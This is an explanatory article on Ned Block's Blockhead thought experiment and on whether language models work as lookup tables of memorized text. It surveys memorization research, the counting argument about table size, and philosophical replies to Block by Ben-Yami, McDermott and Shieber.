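# Blockhead and lookup-table arguments about memorization in language models

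## What would it mean for a language model to be a lookup table?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that continues text. Lookup-table arguments concern how such a program arrives at its answers. Some critics hold that it mostly retrieves text it has memorized. Others reply that no finite machine could store an answer to everything people might type, so the program must be doing something else. The dispute has a precedent in the work of the philosopher of mind Ned Block, who in 1981 described an imaginary machine, now usually called Blockhead, that converses by searching a stored list of sensible conversations.

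Whether a language model resembles that machine depends on what it does with text and on what counts as looking something up.

### From a prompt to the next token

Before a model predicts anything, software splits the prompt (the text a user gives the model) into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of "metaphysics", which is split into "met", "aph" and "ysics" for OpenAI's GPT-4. The splits need not follow meaning or arithmetic. For GPT-3, an earlier model, "940" is one token but "941" is two, "9" and "41".

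Each token then becomes a vector, or list of numbers, and the vectors pass through many layers of calculation. In the transformer, the design behind virtually all large language models, the layers include a step called self-attention. It adjusts the numbers for each token based on the other tokens, giving some more weight than others, so the numbers for "it" can come to depend on the noun that "it" stands for. The calculation ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. It then runs the whole calculation again on the longer text, once for each new token.

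Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that govern this arithmetic. The training text includes encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code. The model gets a passage from this text and assigns probabilities to the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Millière and Buckner report that the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text.

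This description does not include a stored list of answers, but a model that fits it could still contain one, because its parameters might encode large parts of the training text.

### A table and a procedure

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each input with an output, so a machine that uses one retrieves its answers instead of working them out. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the example of the multiplication table from 1 times 1 to 12 times 12, which has 144 entries. A child who wants 7 times 8 finds the row and column and reads off 56. The table has no entry for 13 times 12, but a child who knows long multiplication can work out that the answer is 156 without having seen the question before.

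The two children give identical answers to the 144 questions in the table. On those questions they compute the same function (the same pairing of inputs with outputs) but use different algorithms (methods of getting from input to output). Yetman observes that a table can reproduce any finite function that a more sophisticated process computes.

A language model computes a finite function. If its vocabulary has V tokens and it accepts at most N tokens at a time, the number of possible prompts is V + V² + … + V^N. Although that number is enormous, a list could in principle pair every prompt with the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. A program that randomly drew each token using the listed probabilities would produce output indistinguishable from the model's. Yetman calls this a stochastic lookup table.

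No record of good answers, however long, can prove on its own that a model is not a lookup table, because some possible table contains them all. The evidence has to concern which table the training could have produced. If a child has only ever copied out products up to 12 times 12 and then correctly gives 156 for 12 times 13, that answer needs an explanation other than copying.

If a language model contains a lookup table, its entries need not be stored in separate places, so looking inside the model would not reveal a neat list. Neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, can store more items in a set of numbers than the set has dimensions by letting the items overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and Yetman cites work by Henighan and colleagues showing that individual training examples can overlap in the same way. Calling a model a lookup table therefore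 means claiming that its parameters encode particular inputs together with their outputs, and that all its arithmetic only retrieves them.

### The memorization explanation and its proponents

Memorization, in this debate, means storing particular training examples in a form from which the model can reproduce them. This does happen. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that language models could reproduce some public tabular datasets word for word. Millière and Buckner cite the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI, which documents models outputting long passages of copyrighted articles. They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which neural networks learned randomly assigned labels for huge numbers of examples. No rule connected the examples to their labels, so the networks could only have stored them.

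The memorization explanation is the stronger claim that stored text accounts for the success of language models in general, and that the models do little or no generalization (responding correctly to inputs whose answers were not stored). Yetman names three papers that describe models in roughly this way, but the papers differ considerably, and the first fits the description badly.

That paper is Bender and Koller (2020), *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). It imagines two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who write to each other by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of their messages without knowing what any word refers to, and then cuts in and impersonates one of them. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not keep this up forever without learning what the words mean. People constantly have new things to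 say, so it "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs".

A stimulus-response pair is an entry in a lookup table, and the sentence is a reason for thinking that a table would fail. Bender and Koller do allow that memorizing might earn high scores on tests where nobody expects perfection. They do not claim that the models of 2020 got their results that way. (The word "infinitely" is also too strong for a machine that accepts prompts of limited length. "Unmanageably" would do.)

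The second paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), supplied the best-known phrase in this discussion when it described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed". That passage is about how readers supply a meaning that the text only seems to carry. Yetman notes that the phrase can be read in two ways as a statement about how models work.

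On one reading, the claim is that models combine tokens according to the statistics of their training text. This is true but trivial, because it describes the task models are trained on and leaves open how they perform it. A model that had learned the rules of English grammar or addition because they help predict the next token would fit this description as well as one that had memorized large amounts of text. On the other reading, models store sequences and draw their continuations from them, partly at random. This is a claim about how models work, which might be false, and only on this reading would a model be a lookup table.

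A comment under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes one of the 2021 paper's authors as saying that "parroting" refers to training a model by rewarding it for correctly predicting each next piece of text. This is close to the trivial reading. The paper also warns that people can extract personal information from a model's training text, and more easily from larger models. This is memorization in the strict sense, but the paper presents it as a privacy risk rather than the source of the models' fluency.

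In the third paper, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023, published in Scientific Reports in 2024), Dentella, Günther and colleagues asked whether models parse sentences or exploit "artifacts" of their training text. They wrote questions about short, plain sentences, such as whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary. They put each question repeatedly to seven models and 400 people, collecting 26,680 answers. Overall, the models did no better than chance. Llama 2 and Falcon were right 66 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT-4 83 per cent. The models also changed their answers when a question was repeated, which people almost never did. Yetman quotes the researchers' conclusion that models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns".

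The results support that conclusion only in part. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are little evidence about current ones. Also, probably no one had ever written down those sentences about John, Mary and Lucy with the answers attached. A table filled from the training text would therefore have had no matching entry and could be expected to guess, but so could a bad general method. And a score of 83 per cent would be hard to get from such a table.

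Exploiting an artifact in a test is also different from retrieving a stored answer. Bender and Koller describe work by Niven and Kao on BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when the researchers added altered examples that removed a telltale link between certain words and certain answers. BERT had relied on a crude rule of thumb. Such a rule can be applied to sentences that nobody has stored, so showing that a model is shallow does not show that it is a lookup table.

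Some critics object to more than memorization. Leivada (2025), who co-wrote the comprehension study, summed up its message as being that intelligence and reasoning cannot emerge as a side product of statistical inference. Whether or not this is right, it applies to statistical inference of every kind, including cases where a system generalizes by inferring a rule from statistics and applying it to new cases.

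### Lookup as a null hypothesis

Millière and Buckner suggest treating the idea that language models are mere Blockheads as a null hypothesis and asking what evidence would refute it. In statistics, a null hypothesis is the default assumption that researchers keep until the data make it untenable.

For more than a century, comparative psychologists have followed Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not credit an animal with sophisticated thought when something simpler, such as a reflex or ordinary conditioning, would explain its behaviour. For a language model, the simple explanation to rule out first, or null hypothesis, is retrieval from memory. Millière and Buckner compare this to a student who finds an exam's answer key online and copies it out. The examiner learns nothing from the student's perfect score. A model's score may be similarly uninformative if its training text contained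 the test questions, a problem called data contamination. *Elephants Never Forget* found that memorized datasets did lead to invalid estimates of how well models perform. Millière and Buckner do not believe the null hypothesis, however. They argue that models can regurgitate training text but can also blend patterns from it into new text.

This seems the right place to put the burden of proof, provided the table's entries must come from the training text, their only possible source. A table can reproduce any finite function, so if the sceptic could fill it in freely after seeing the results, no result could refute the null hypothesis, and it would be useless. With the restriction, the hypothesis predicts that a model will fail on prompts whose answers the training text did not supply.

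The prediction is hard to test because the training text is vast and companies such as OpenAI do not publish theirs. Refuting it for one kind of prompt also doesn't refute it for others, because the same model may recite a famous poem from storage and still compute the answer to a sum.

### The counting argument

There is an argument that promises to get round the trouble of finding out what a model has read. If no possible storage could hold enough answers, the contents of the training text hardly matter. Set out in steps, it runs:

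1. A language model has finite storage.
2. The possible prompts vastly outnumber the separate answers that this storage could hold.
3. The model answers most of those prompts well.
4. So the model does not retrieve a separately stored answer for each of them.

The first step is empirical but hardly controversial. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and a computer stores each one with limited precision. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses measurements to estimate, in bits, how much information the parameters hold in practice.

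Step 2 is arithmetic once we know the storage, the vocabulary size and the maximum prompt length. Multiplication again shows how quickly a lookup table grows. The table up to 12 times 12 has 144 entries. A table for every pair of whole numbers below a million has a trillion entries, and allowing one more digit in each number makes that a hundred trillion. The instructions for long multiplication still fit on the same half page. A table of prompts grows even faster, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary.

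Step 3 is empirical, and the argument depends mostly on it. Most strings of tokens are gibberish with no good answer, so "most" has to mean most of the prompts in some more sensible collection, which anyone making the argument needs to specify. Nobody can try most of the possible prompts, so the evidence will come from samples. A sample of common questions is a poor test because their answers are the most likely to be in the training text.

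Bender and Koller agree with proponents of the counting argument that there are too many possible messages to memorize, but the two sides draw different conclusions. Bender and Koller expect a system that relies on memorizing to be found out eventually. Proponents of the counting argument observe that the model keeps giving good answers and infer that it cannot be relying on memorizing.

Step 4 follows from the other three and rules out only a table with a separate entry for every prompt that the model answers well. The model could still retrieve many of its answers, and a single stored entry could serve many similar prompts, as in approximate lookup, where the machine returns the answer stored for the nearest entry.

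## What did Ned Block's lookup machine show about intelligence?

Ned Block used his machine to attack the view that a thing is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it, no matter how it arrives at its responses. He did not offer the machine as a theory of how any real program worked. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argues for psychologism, the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. He uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, as opposed to being cleverer than someone else.

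### Intelligence as a capacity

The view Block attacked grew out of the Turing Test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A human judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, say an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

Block first objects that whether a machine thinks should not depend on who judges it in a Turing test. A judge might unfairly fail an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or pass an unintelligent one because the judge is easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words and returning stock replies, so a sentence containing "father" would bring up one of its questions about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

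Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. For the sake of argument, he grants that his opponents can define a "sensible" reply without relying on the idea of intelligence, although he doubts it. On the resulting view, intelligence is the disposition to produce sensible verbal responses to any sequence of verbal inputs. The word "any" matters because a machine might pass one test by luck. To count as intelligent, it must also be disposed to respond sensibly to questions the judge didn't ask.

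This is a form of behaviourism, the doctrine that mental states consist in behaviour or in tendencies to behave. Philosophers had already objected to behaviourism about states such as pain and desire. People can hide pain, and perfect actors can fake it. What a desire leads someone to do also depends on her other mental states. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will not reach for one if she thinks it is axle grease.

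Block observes that these objections are weaker against the behaviourist view of intelligence. They show that an intelligent being may lack the disposition to respond sensibly, because she is paralysed or thinks it wiser to seem stupid, but not that an unintelligent being could have it. An actor can fake pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could fake an hour of intelligent conversation on any subject the judge chooses.

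Block then replaces "disposition" with "capacity" in the definition, so that even the paralysed person is no longer a counterexample. A disposition is roughly a set of statements of the form "if input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". The statements that describe a capacity also mention internal state, and have the form "if it is in state *s* and input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". A paralysed person has no disposition to answer questions, but she has the capacity, because she would answer them if her nerves and muscles worked. Someone who feigns stupidity also has the capacity, because she would answer them if she stopped wanting to feign it. Block calls the revised definition the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. A strict behaviourist might think that mentioning internal states already concedes too much, but Block wants to show that even this concession will not save the view.

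Turing may never have held the view that Block attacked. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Turing treated passing the test as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. In a 1952 radio broadcast, Turing said that asking whether a machine could pass was not the same as asking whether machines think, but was "near enough for our present purposes".

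### How the machine works

The computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy suggested in 1956 that a machine could beat the Turing test with a giant table. As McDermott reports, they concluded that a definition of thinking would have to include something about how a machine arrives at its responses. Block was later the first to analyse the table idea at length.

Block calls a string of sentences *typable* if people could type it, one sentence after another, in an hour or less. A keyboard has a limited number of keys and nobody types infinitely fast, so the number of typable strings is finite. He then imagines a large team of programmers, with a great deal of time and money, picking out the *sensible* strings, those that read as a conversation in which at least one party's contributions are reasonable. If the parties take turns and the machine goes second, a string is sensible when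 every even-numbered sentence is a reasonable thing to say at that point. The odd-numbered sentences come from the judge and can be anything. A nonsensical reply is reasonable if the judge has just asked for nonsense.

The team records all the sensible strings on tape, and the conversation goes like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
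3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

The machine repeats this until the hour is up. It always finds a string, because the tape holds every sensible conversation, including one for each strange thing the judge might say next. It matches the whole conversation so far, not just the last remark. If the judge gives her name at the start and asks for it forty minutes later, the matching strings all begin with her name, and the sensible ones go on to repeat it.

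Block also describes a version that searches a tree. The programmers write down every possible opening remark and one sensible reply to each. Below each reply they write every remark that the judge could make next, again with one reply to each, and so on. A conversation is a path from the top of the tree to the bottom. The tree contains each opening only once, while the list repeats it in every string that starts with it.

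To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might imitate a particular person. Block proposes his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block's later retelling, calls her Aunt Bubbles and gives some of her lines. Asked to explain general relativity, she might tell the judge to ask her nephew, who is the professor. If the judge types a row of x's and y's, she might say that her nephew had warned her about weird messages. Her knowledge of the news would stop at the date of the recording, but a castaway who had heard no news for twenty-five years could still be intelligent.

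McDermott noticed that a machine imitating Aunt Bertha would have to match her timing as well as her words. She would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a judge would soon detect a machine that always replied at the same speed. Storing the time at which each character of a reply should appear would solve this problem.

Block thinks the method extends beyond typing. A robot whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots could receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, and programmers could in principle choose a movement for each. An unintelligent robot could then do whatever an intelligent person would do. McDermott is wary of this extension because the programmers would have to foresee everything in the robot's surroundings that might affect it, including passing aircraft and a judge who wants a game of ping-pong. The argument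 about conversation does not depend on the robot example.

### From the machine to psychologism

In Block's judgement the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". His case against the neo-Turing Test conception can be set out in four steps:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of verbal inputs, nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence.
2. The string-searching machine is possible, and it would have the capacity.
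3. The machine would not be intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not that capacity.

Establishing psychologism requires a slightly stronger example. Suppose the programmers have a complete theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology and use it to fill the tree with exactly what she would say. For an hour, the machine would respond to anything just as she would. Since only she is intelligent, the difference must lie in something other than what they say or would say, and Block locates it in how they process information. He admits that his original machine does not quite establish this, because a machine that gives sensible answers need not match any real person, but he considers it close enough.

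Block's thesis rules out some kinds of processing as too poor for intelligence without requiring intelligent beings to be alike inside. He imagines Martians who contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work by quite different mechanisms from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they are not intelligent. He objects that the lookup machine's processing lacks the necessary "richness", though he admits he cannot say much about what richness is. He does not think he has to, since we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one.

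The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed saving the definition by adding the condition that sensible responses show intelligence only if the system avoids a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This condition excludes the table, but it restricts internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism.

Block also doubts that the condition would exclude every unintelligent impostor. He describes a computer that tracks every particle in your body and works out what your fingers would type. It repeatedly solves the same equations, so it can avoid a combinatorial explosion, and he thinks it is arguably not intelligent either. This example is much less persuasive than the table because the computer does an enormous amount of work on each question. Someone who dismisses the table at once might well hesitate here. Block says he has only sketched the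 argument.

### Echoes and accidents

Block's argument depends mostly on the claim that the machine is not intelligent. His main reason is that a programmer thought of every clever thing it says, so if the machine makes a pun, the credit belongs to whoever put the pun on the tape.

Block's argument leaves room for intelligent computers, even though programmers design every computer. Programmers could give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems. Block argues that what the machine then did with those methods would be its own achievement, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child even though the parents had a lot to do with it. In the string-searching machine, however, the programmers wrote each reply for the specific conversation in which it appears.

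A two-way radio also produces sensible replies that someone else thought of, but it has no capacity to answer on its own because the person at the other end has to hear the question. The lookup machine can answer on its own because its programmers finished their work before the conversation began. It therefore has the capacity that the definition requires, which makes it a counterexample, unlike the radio. Similarly, someone who knows only English could memorize strings of Chinese and take part in a conversation that she did not understand.

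Our ordinary concept of intelligence already lets us discount a performance that only copies someone else's. Block uses this point to answer critics who might say he has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a rule about a thing's insides, when we normally call things intelligent because of what they can do. He tells a chess story that he had heard was true. A man plays two grandmasters at the same time, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so that in effect they play each other. Anyone who took him for a genius would take it back on learning his method, and would not be using the word in a new sense.

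The story shows that the man's moves are no evidence that he is intelligent, but he may be intelligent anyway. Block needs to show that the machine is not intelligent, and removing a reason to think it is does not show that.

Block gives a better argument in a footnote, where he explains that the machine is unintelligent because its replies are *mere* echoes, produced by only the most elementary sort of processing. To separate the echoing from the processing, he imagines an identical machine that comes into existence through a cosmic accident. No one wrote its replies, so they echo nobody, but he says the machine would be just as unintelligent.

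If Block is right about the accident, the programmers explain how the table came to contain good answers, but not why the machine lacks intelligence. It must lack intelligence because finding a matching string and typing its next sentence is not thinking, however long the list. Millière and Buckner report that philosophers generally agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent. But this is a judgement about a case very far from anything we have met, and Block supports it mostly by describing how simple the process is.

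Block also considers what he would say if people, himself included, turned out to process information as his machine does. He admits that he is not sure. If the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, he would have to concede that the machine is intelligent. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would exist in that case and remain an atheist. Block's position commits him only to the empirical claim that people do not think by searching strings. He readily makes that claim, since nobody recorded his argument and a reader's reply to it long ago and put them in the reader's brain. In another footnote, however, he suggests that string-searchers fail a minimum requirement for intelligence. On that view, if people turned out to be string-searchers, neither they nor the machine would be intelligent.

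### Is the fault in the machine's behaviour?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine is unintelligent but thinks that Block is wrong about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in the nature of its processing. He explained in an interview with Richard Marshall that we know the machine lacks intelligence because it can reproduce only answers that someone gave it in advance. If the programmers had given it unintelligent answers, it would have answered unintelligently. We can see this without knowing anything about its mechanism. In his view, the machine fools the judge only because the judge doesn't know this about its linguistic capacities, so the example supports behaviourism.

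This is partly right. Most people who dismiss the machine probably do so as soon as they hear that programmers wrote its answers beforehand, and learning that it used index cards instead of tape would not change their minds. But "can reproduce only answers given to it in advance" does not seem to describe the machine's behaviour. Aunt Bertha and the machine that matches her reply for reply would produce identical records of every possible hour of conversation, though only the machine is reproducing stored answers. To tell which was which, you would have to learn where the replies came from. Also, the machine that arose by accident was not given any answers, so if it is unintelligent too, the reason must be something else.

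The point about unintelligent answers doesn't settle the matter either. A machine with a different table would behave differently, but so would Aunt Bertha if someone had interfered enough with her brain. The machine is peculiar in how it is organized inside. Its replies depend on separate entries, so a programmer can change one reply at one point in one conversation by changing a single entry, without affecting anything else.

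Ben-Yami might look for a behavioural difference after the hour ends, when the machine has no more replies but Aunt Bertha can carry on talking. Block replied to this kind of objection that the programmers could prepare for a test of any fixed length, and that people do not go on for ever either, because they die. He accepted that there may still be a real difference, since perhaps people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got bored, and the machine could not. But stating this difference requires distinguishing a person's memory and motivation from the mechanisms that handle language, and a behaviourist is not supposed to rely on such distinctions.

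In the interview with Marshall, Ben-Yami rejects the behaviourism of Block's targets. He argues that the criteria for what someone thinks include more than behaviour, but must concern what is public or could be made public. He rules out anything "essentially private", including unknown physiological processes. This lets him count the machine's stock of prepared answers against it, because anyone could open the machine and read the tape. But the processing that Block describes is public in the same sense. Ben-Yami and Block still disagree about hidden processes that leave no public trace, but the lookup machine does not seem to be an example of one.

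### Could the table be a mind that someone has optimized?

McDermott goes further than Ben-Yami and questions whether the machine is unintelligent at all. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind, and we are willing to say the program has mental states. Programs can often run faster if they store results in advance instead of working them out each time. If a computer automatically applied this kind of transformation to the mind program as thoroughly as possible, the result could be Block's table, with no team of writers composing the replies. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we grant the original program. The table would have "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan", because it runs out after an hour.

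He thinks people reach the opposite conclusion because they compare a person with the trivial program that searches the table, when they should compare the person with the whole table.

McDermott's argument works well against the idea that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers, since he has replaced them with an automatic procedure. It is weaker against Block's footnote about processing. Someone could build the multiplication table up to 12 times 12 by doing long multiplication 144 times, but a child who read 56 off the finished table would not be multiplying, because the table stores only the answers. If intelligence lies in the method, the optimized program has lost it, and anyone who insists that the program is still intelligent is assuming that psychologism is false.

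McDermott could fairly answer that Block assumes the opposite. McDermott concludes only that we cannot dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent. That seems right, though Block's verdict that it is not intelligent remains more plausible.

### Two opposite uses of Blockhead

Sceptics about language models use Blockhead to argue that good conversation does not prove intelligence. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Jones and Bergen in which people took GPT-4 for human at least 30 per cent of the time in a version of the Turing Test, which meets the standard Turing set. If Block is right, this result leaves open whether GPT-4 thinks, and sceptics offer memorization as the alternative explanation. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), how serious a threat memorization poses depends on what one claims about the models. A system that has only memorized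 can still carry information about the world, but it may have no model of the world to reason with.

Defenders of language models use the same machine in the counting argument, which holds that a model is not a Blockhead because the table would be impossibly large. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) accepts that Blockhead would pass the Turing Test without understanding anything, and adds that a table covering every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10^400 entries.

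It also proposes a score on which lookup tables do badly. For a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each, the score is log₂ *m* divided by the total storage, *mb*. A table with a thousand 10-bit entries scores about 0.001, and one with a million 20-bit entries scores about 0.000001, so the score falls as the table grows. A compact program that gave the same answers would score higher. The score is therefore consistent with Block's psychologism, because two systems with identical behaviour can score differently.

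These uses of Blockhead are compatible because Block's argument concerns what is conceivable, while the defenders' concerns what can physically exist. Block was attacking a definition. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to respond sensibly to anything", an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. A single coherent description of such a machine is therefore enough to refute the definition, even if the machine is too big to exist, as Block says in his later account. The defenders are talking about machines that companies have built. If a complete table of conversations could not exist, then no actual model is one.

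McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing by arguing that he needed to claim only that, in the actual world, anything that does well in his test thinks. A machine that could not exist is not a counterexample to that claim. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculates in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that physical limits would let a memorizing machine keep going for only about 27 seconds. In an earlier article, he granted that passing the test cannot logically guarantee intelligence, but argued that the test can still reveal the further conditions its critics demand.

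A sceptic who cites Block has shown that a good conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it can still be good evidence of it. To conclude that a particular model is unintelligent for Block's reason, the sceptic would have to show that it works by lookup. Yetman separates the question of whether real models work this way from the older question of whether a suitably programmed machine could understand or be intelligent.

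The defenders' argument is also incomplete. They argue from how a model must work, so they accept that its inner workings matter, but a complete table is only one way a machine could converse without intelligence. ELIZA used key words and stock replies rather than a table of conversations, and Block thought it too was "totally without intelligence".

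## Could a machine that stores every conversation exist?

Block's machine needs a stored reply for everything a judge might say in an hour. Estimates of the number of entries differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, but all far exceed the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

### Counting the conversations

The best-known estimate comes from an objection that Block raises against his own argument. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them also make sense, and that an hour's test uses about 100 sentences. If each of the 100 sentences could be any of the 10^15, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings.

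This figure could be too high or too low. Most of the strings it includes are not conversations, since their sentences are unrelated. But the judge doesn't have to make sense or stick to twenty words, and the machine must have a reply stored for whatever she types.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, by Kang-Sin Choi, counts words instead of sentences. Its 10^400 entries, mentioned earlier, are the 10,000^100 possible strings of 100 words. Picking one word out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so a stored reply of 100 words takes about 1,300 bits and the whole table about 10^403. (The paper later writes 10^400 bits, but a factor of a thousand hardly matters here.)

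Most of those 100-word strings are gibberish. A table limited to ordinary English would be much smaller, but still too large to build. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word. At that rate, there are about 2^500, or 10^150, possible 100-word strings of ordinary English, which is 10^70 entries for every atom in the observable universe.

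McDermott describes in more detail what the table must contain. He lets the judge type messages of up to 500 characters, drawn from a set of 95, which allows about 7 × 10^988 messages. He then limits each message to 85 words, nearly all from a list of the 10,000 most common, with a small allowance for punctuation and invented words such as names. That leaves about 3 × 10^367 messages, and the machine needs a branch for each of them at every turn. For an hour of fifty exchanges, he estimates that the whole tree has 10^17,500 nodes, but 10^367 raised to the fiftieth power is 10^18,350.

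Even this tree leaves out the timing of the judge's typing. A judge could type "Mary had a little lamb" twice, once slowly and once quickly, and ask which was faster. To answer, the machine would need a separate entry for every rhythm in which she might type each message. McDermott avoids this by assuming that the machine receives each message only when it is complete.

### Why infinity does not settle the matter

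It would be convenient to have a proof that no table could work, however large. Choi offers one for arithmetic. It concerns the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Choi's Proposition 1 states that the arithmetic part of any finite rulebook that passes the Turing Test in Chinese must be an algorithm and not a lookup table. The proof is short:

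1. Chinese can name every whole number, so there are infinitely many arithmetic questions to ask in it.
2. A table needs a separate entry for each question, and every entry takes up some space.
3. A table for all of them would therefore need infinite space, which a finite rulebook does not have.

The proof works if the judge may ask a question of any length, but Block's test lasts an hour. The judge can type only so many digits in that time, so the number of possible questions is finite and a finite table could answer them all. Choi admits that for bounded domains Block's challenge "appears to survive", and relies on the storage estimate instead.

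Removing the time limit would not entirely rule out Block's machine either. Block describes a version whose programmers keep adding to the strings during the conversation, without seeing what the judge types. This version could converse indefinitely, and Proposition 1 would not apply to it because its rulebook is never finished.

In 2009, the computer scientist Hector Levesque gave the example of adding twenty ten-digit numbers. There are 10^10 such numbers if we allow leading zeros, so there are (10^10)^20, or 10^200, possible lists to add. That total is finite, and a judge could type any one of the lists in a few minutes. But no table could hold all the answers, while the instructions for adding a column of figures fit on a page.

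The order of the numbers doesn't affect the total, so the machine could use a smaller table if it sorted each list before looking it up. This would cut the table by a factor of about 10^18, but more than 10^180 entries would remain. The machine would also be doing some work on the question, if only sorting, before it retrieved an answer.

### Block's replies

Block's main reply to the objection about size is that a machine only has to be conceivable to refute an analysis of the concept of intelligence.

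An opponent might answer that the link between intelligence and sensible conversation was meant as a law of psychology, not a conceptual truth. Block replies that the machine's size would at most break laws of physics. He imagines a region where matter is infinitely divisible, so the tapes fit into a space the size of a human head, and creatures as small as electrons could do the recording. He argues that people with our psychology could live alongside these creatures, so the supposed law would be false there even though human psychology was the same.

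This reply is weaker than the first. Someone who proposes a law of psychology usually means it to hold for minds in a universe like ours, and it is hard to say what would stay the same if the physics changed that much. But Block does not need this reply if his opponents were analysing a concept.

McDermott objects that even if some region had room for the table, the machine would not be legitimate, because someone has to write the replies. It would be cheating if a tiny actor answered the judge live, pretending to be Aunt Bertha. Now suppose 10^367 actors each prepare a reply to one possible message, and the machine plays back whichever reply is needed. The judge is still talking to actors, with a delay. The actors could then prepare replies two messages ahead, then three, and so on until they have covered the whole hour. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors.

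There seems to be such a point. While the actors are working two or three messages ahead, they use what the judge has already typed to choose which branches to continue. Once they have prepared the whole hour in advance, they no longer need to hear from her. Block used this difference to distinguish his machine from a two-way radio.

Block also suggests that a variant of his machine might be physically possible in our own universe. His first two suggestions are easy to check against his own numbers:

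- *Use the tree.* The tree stores only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's fifty sentences multiply the possibilities. That reduces 10^1500 to (10^15)^50, or 10^750.
- *Use fewer words.* The test could be held in Basic English, which has a vocabulary of 850 words. Suppose, generously, that this left only a million sentences for the judge to choose from. Fifty turns would still give 10^300 paths through the tree.

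The tree would have more paths than the universe has atoms unless the judge chose each of her fifty remarks from a list of no more than about forty.

His third suggestion is to require the machine only to do as well as most people. The original machine never makes a mistake, but people misread sentences and get bored. Some would talk about whatever came into their heads, and others would spend the hour complaining about the test. A machine held to this lower standard might combine "a relatively small number of trees" with tricks like those of ELIZA, the program that imitated a psychiatrist.

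The machine can save a great deal of memory by ignoring some of what the judge says. If it responds to a remark by chatting about its garden, every remark it might have ignored this way can lead to the same branch. But the judge can easily expose this by asking what she just said. The machine couldn't reliably answer, as a bored person usually could, because the shared branch doesn't record which remark she made.

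Block concedes that such tricks "merely postpone, but do not avoid the inevitable combinatorial explosion". For a long enough test, any machine of this type would be so large that making it larger would turn it into a black hole. He hopes only that this limit lies beyond the length needed to imitate human conversation.

McDermott does not think Block is entitled to the tricks. Suppose a judge says that her name is Pradeep and that she will ask about it later. An exhaustive tree needs a separate branch for every name she might have given. A programmer would instead store the name in a single memory location, fetch it when needed, and merge all the branches into one. This is an ordinary programming technique, and there is no obvious reason to allow it but exclude others. If "tricks" covers programming techniques in general, then any program that passed the Turing Test would count as a table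 plus some tricks, and describing it that way would not help us decide whether it was intelligent.

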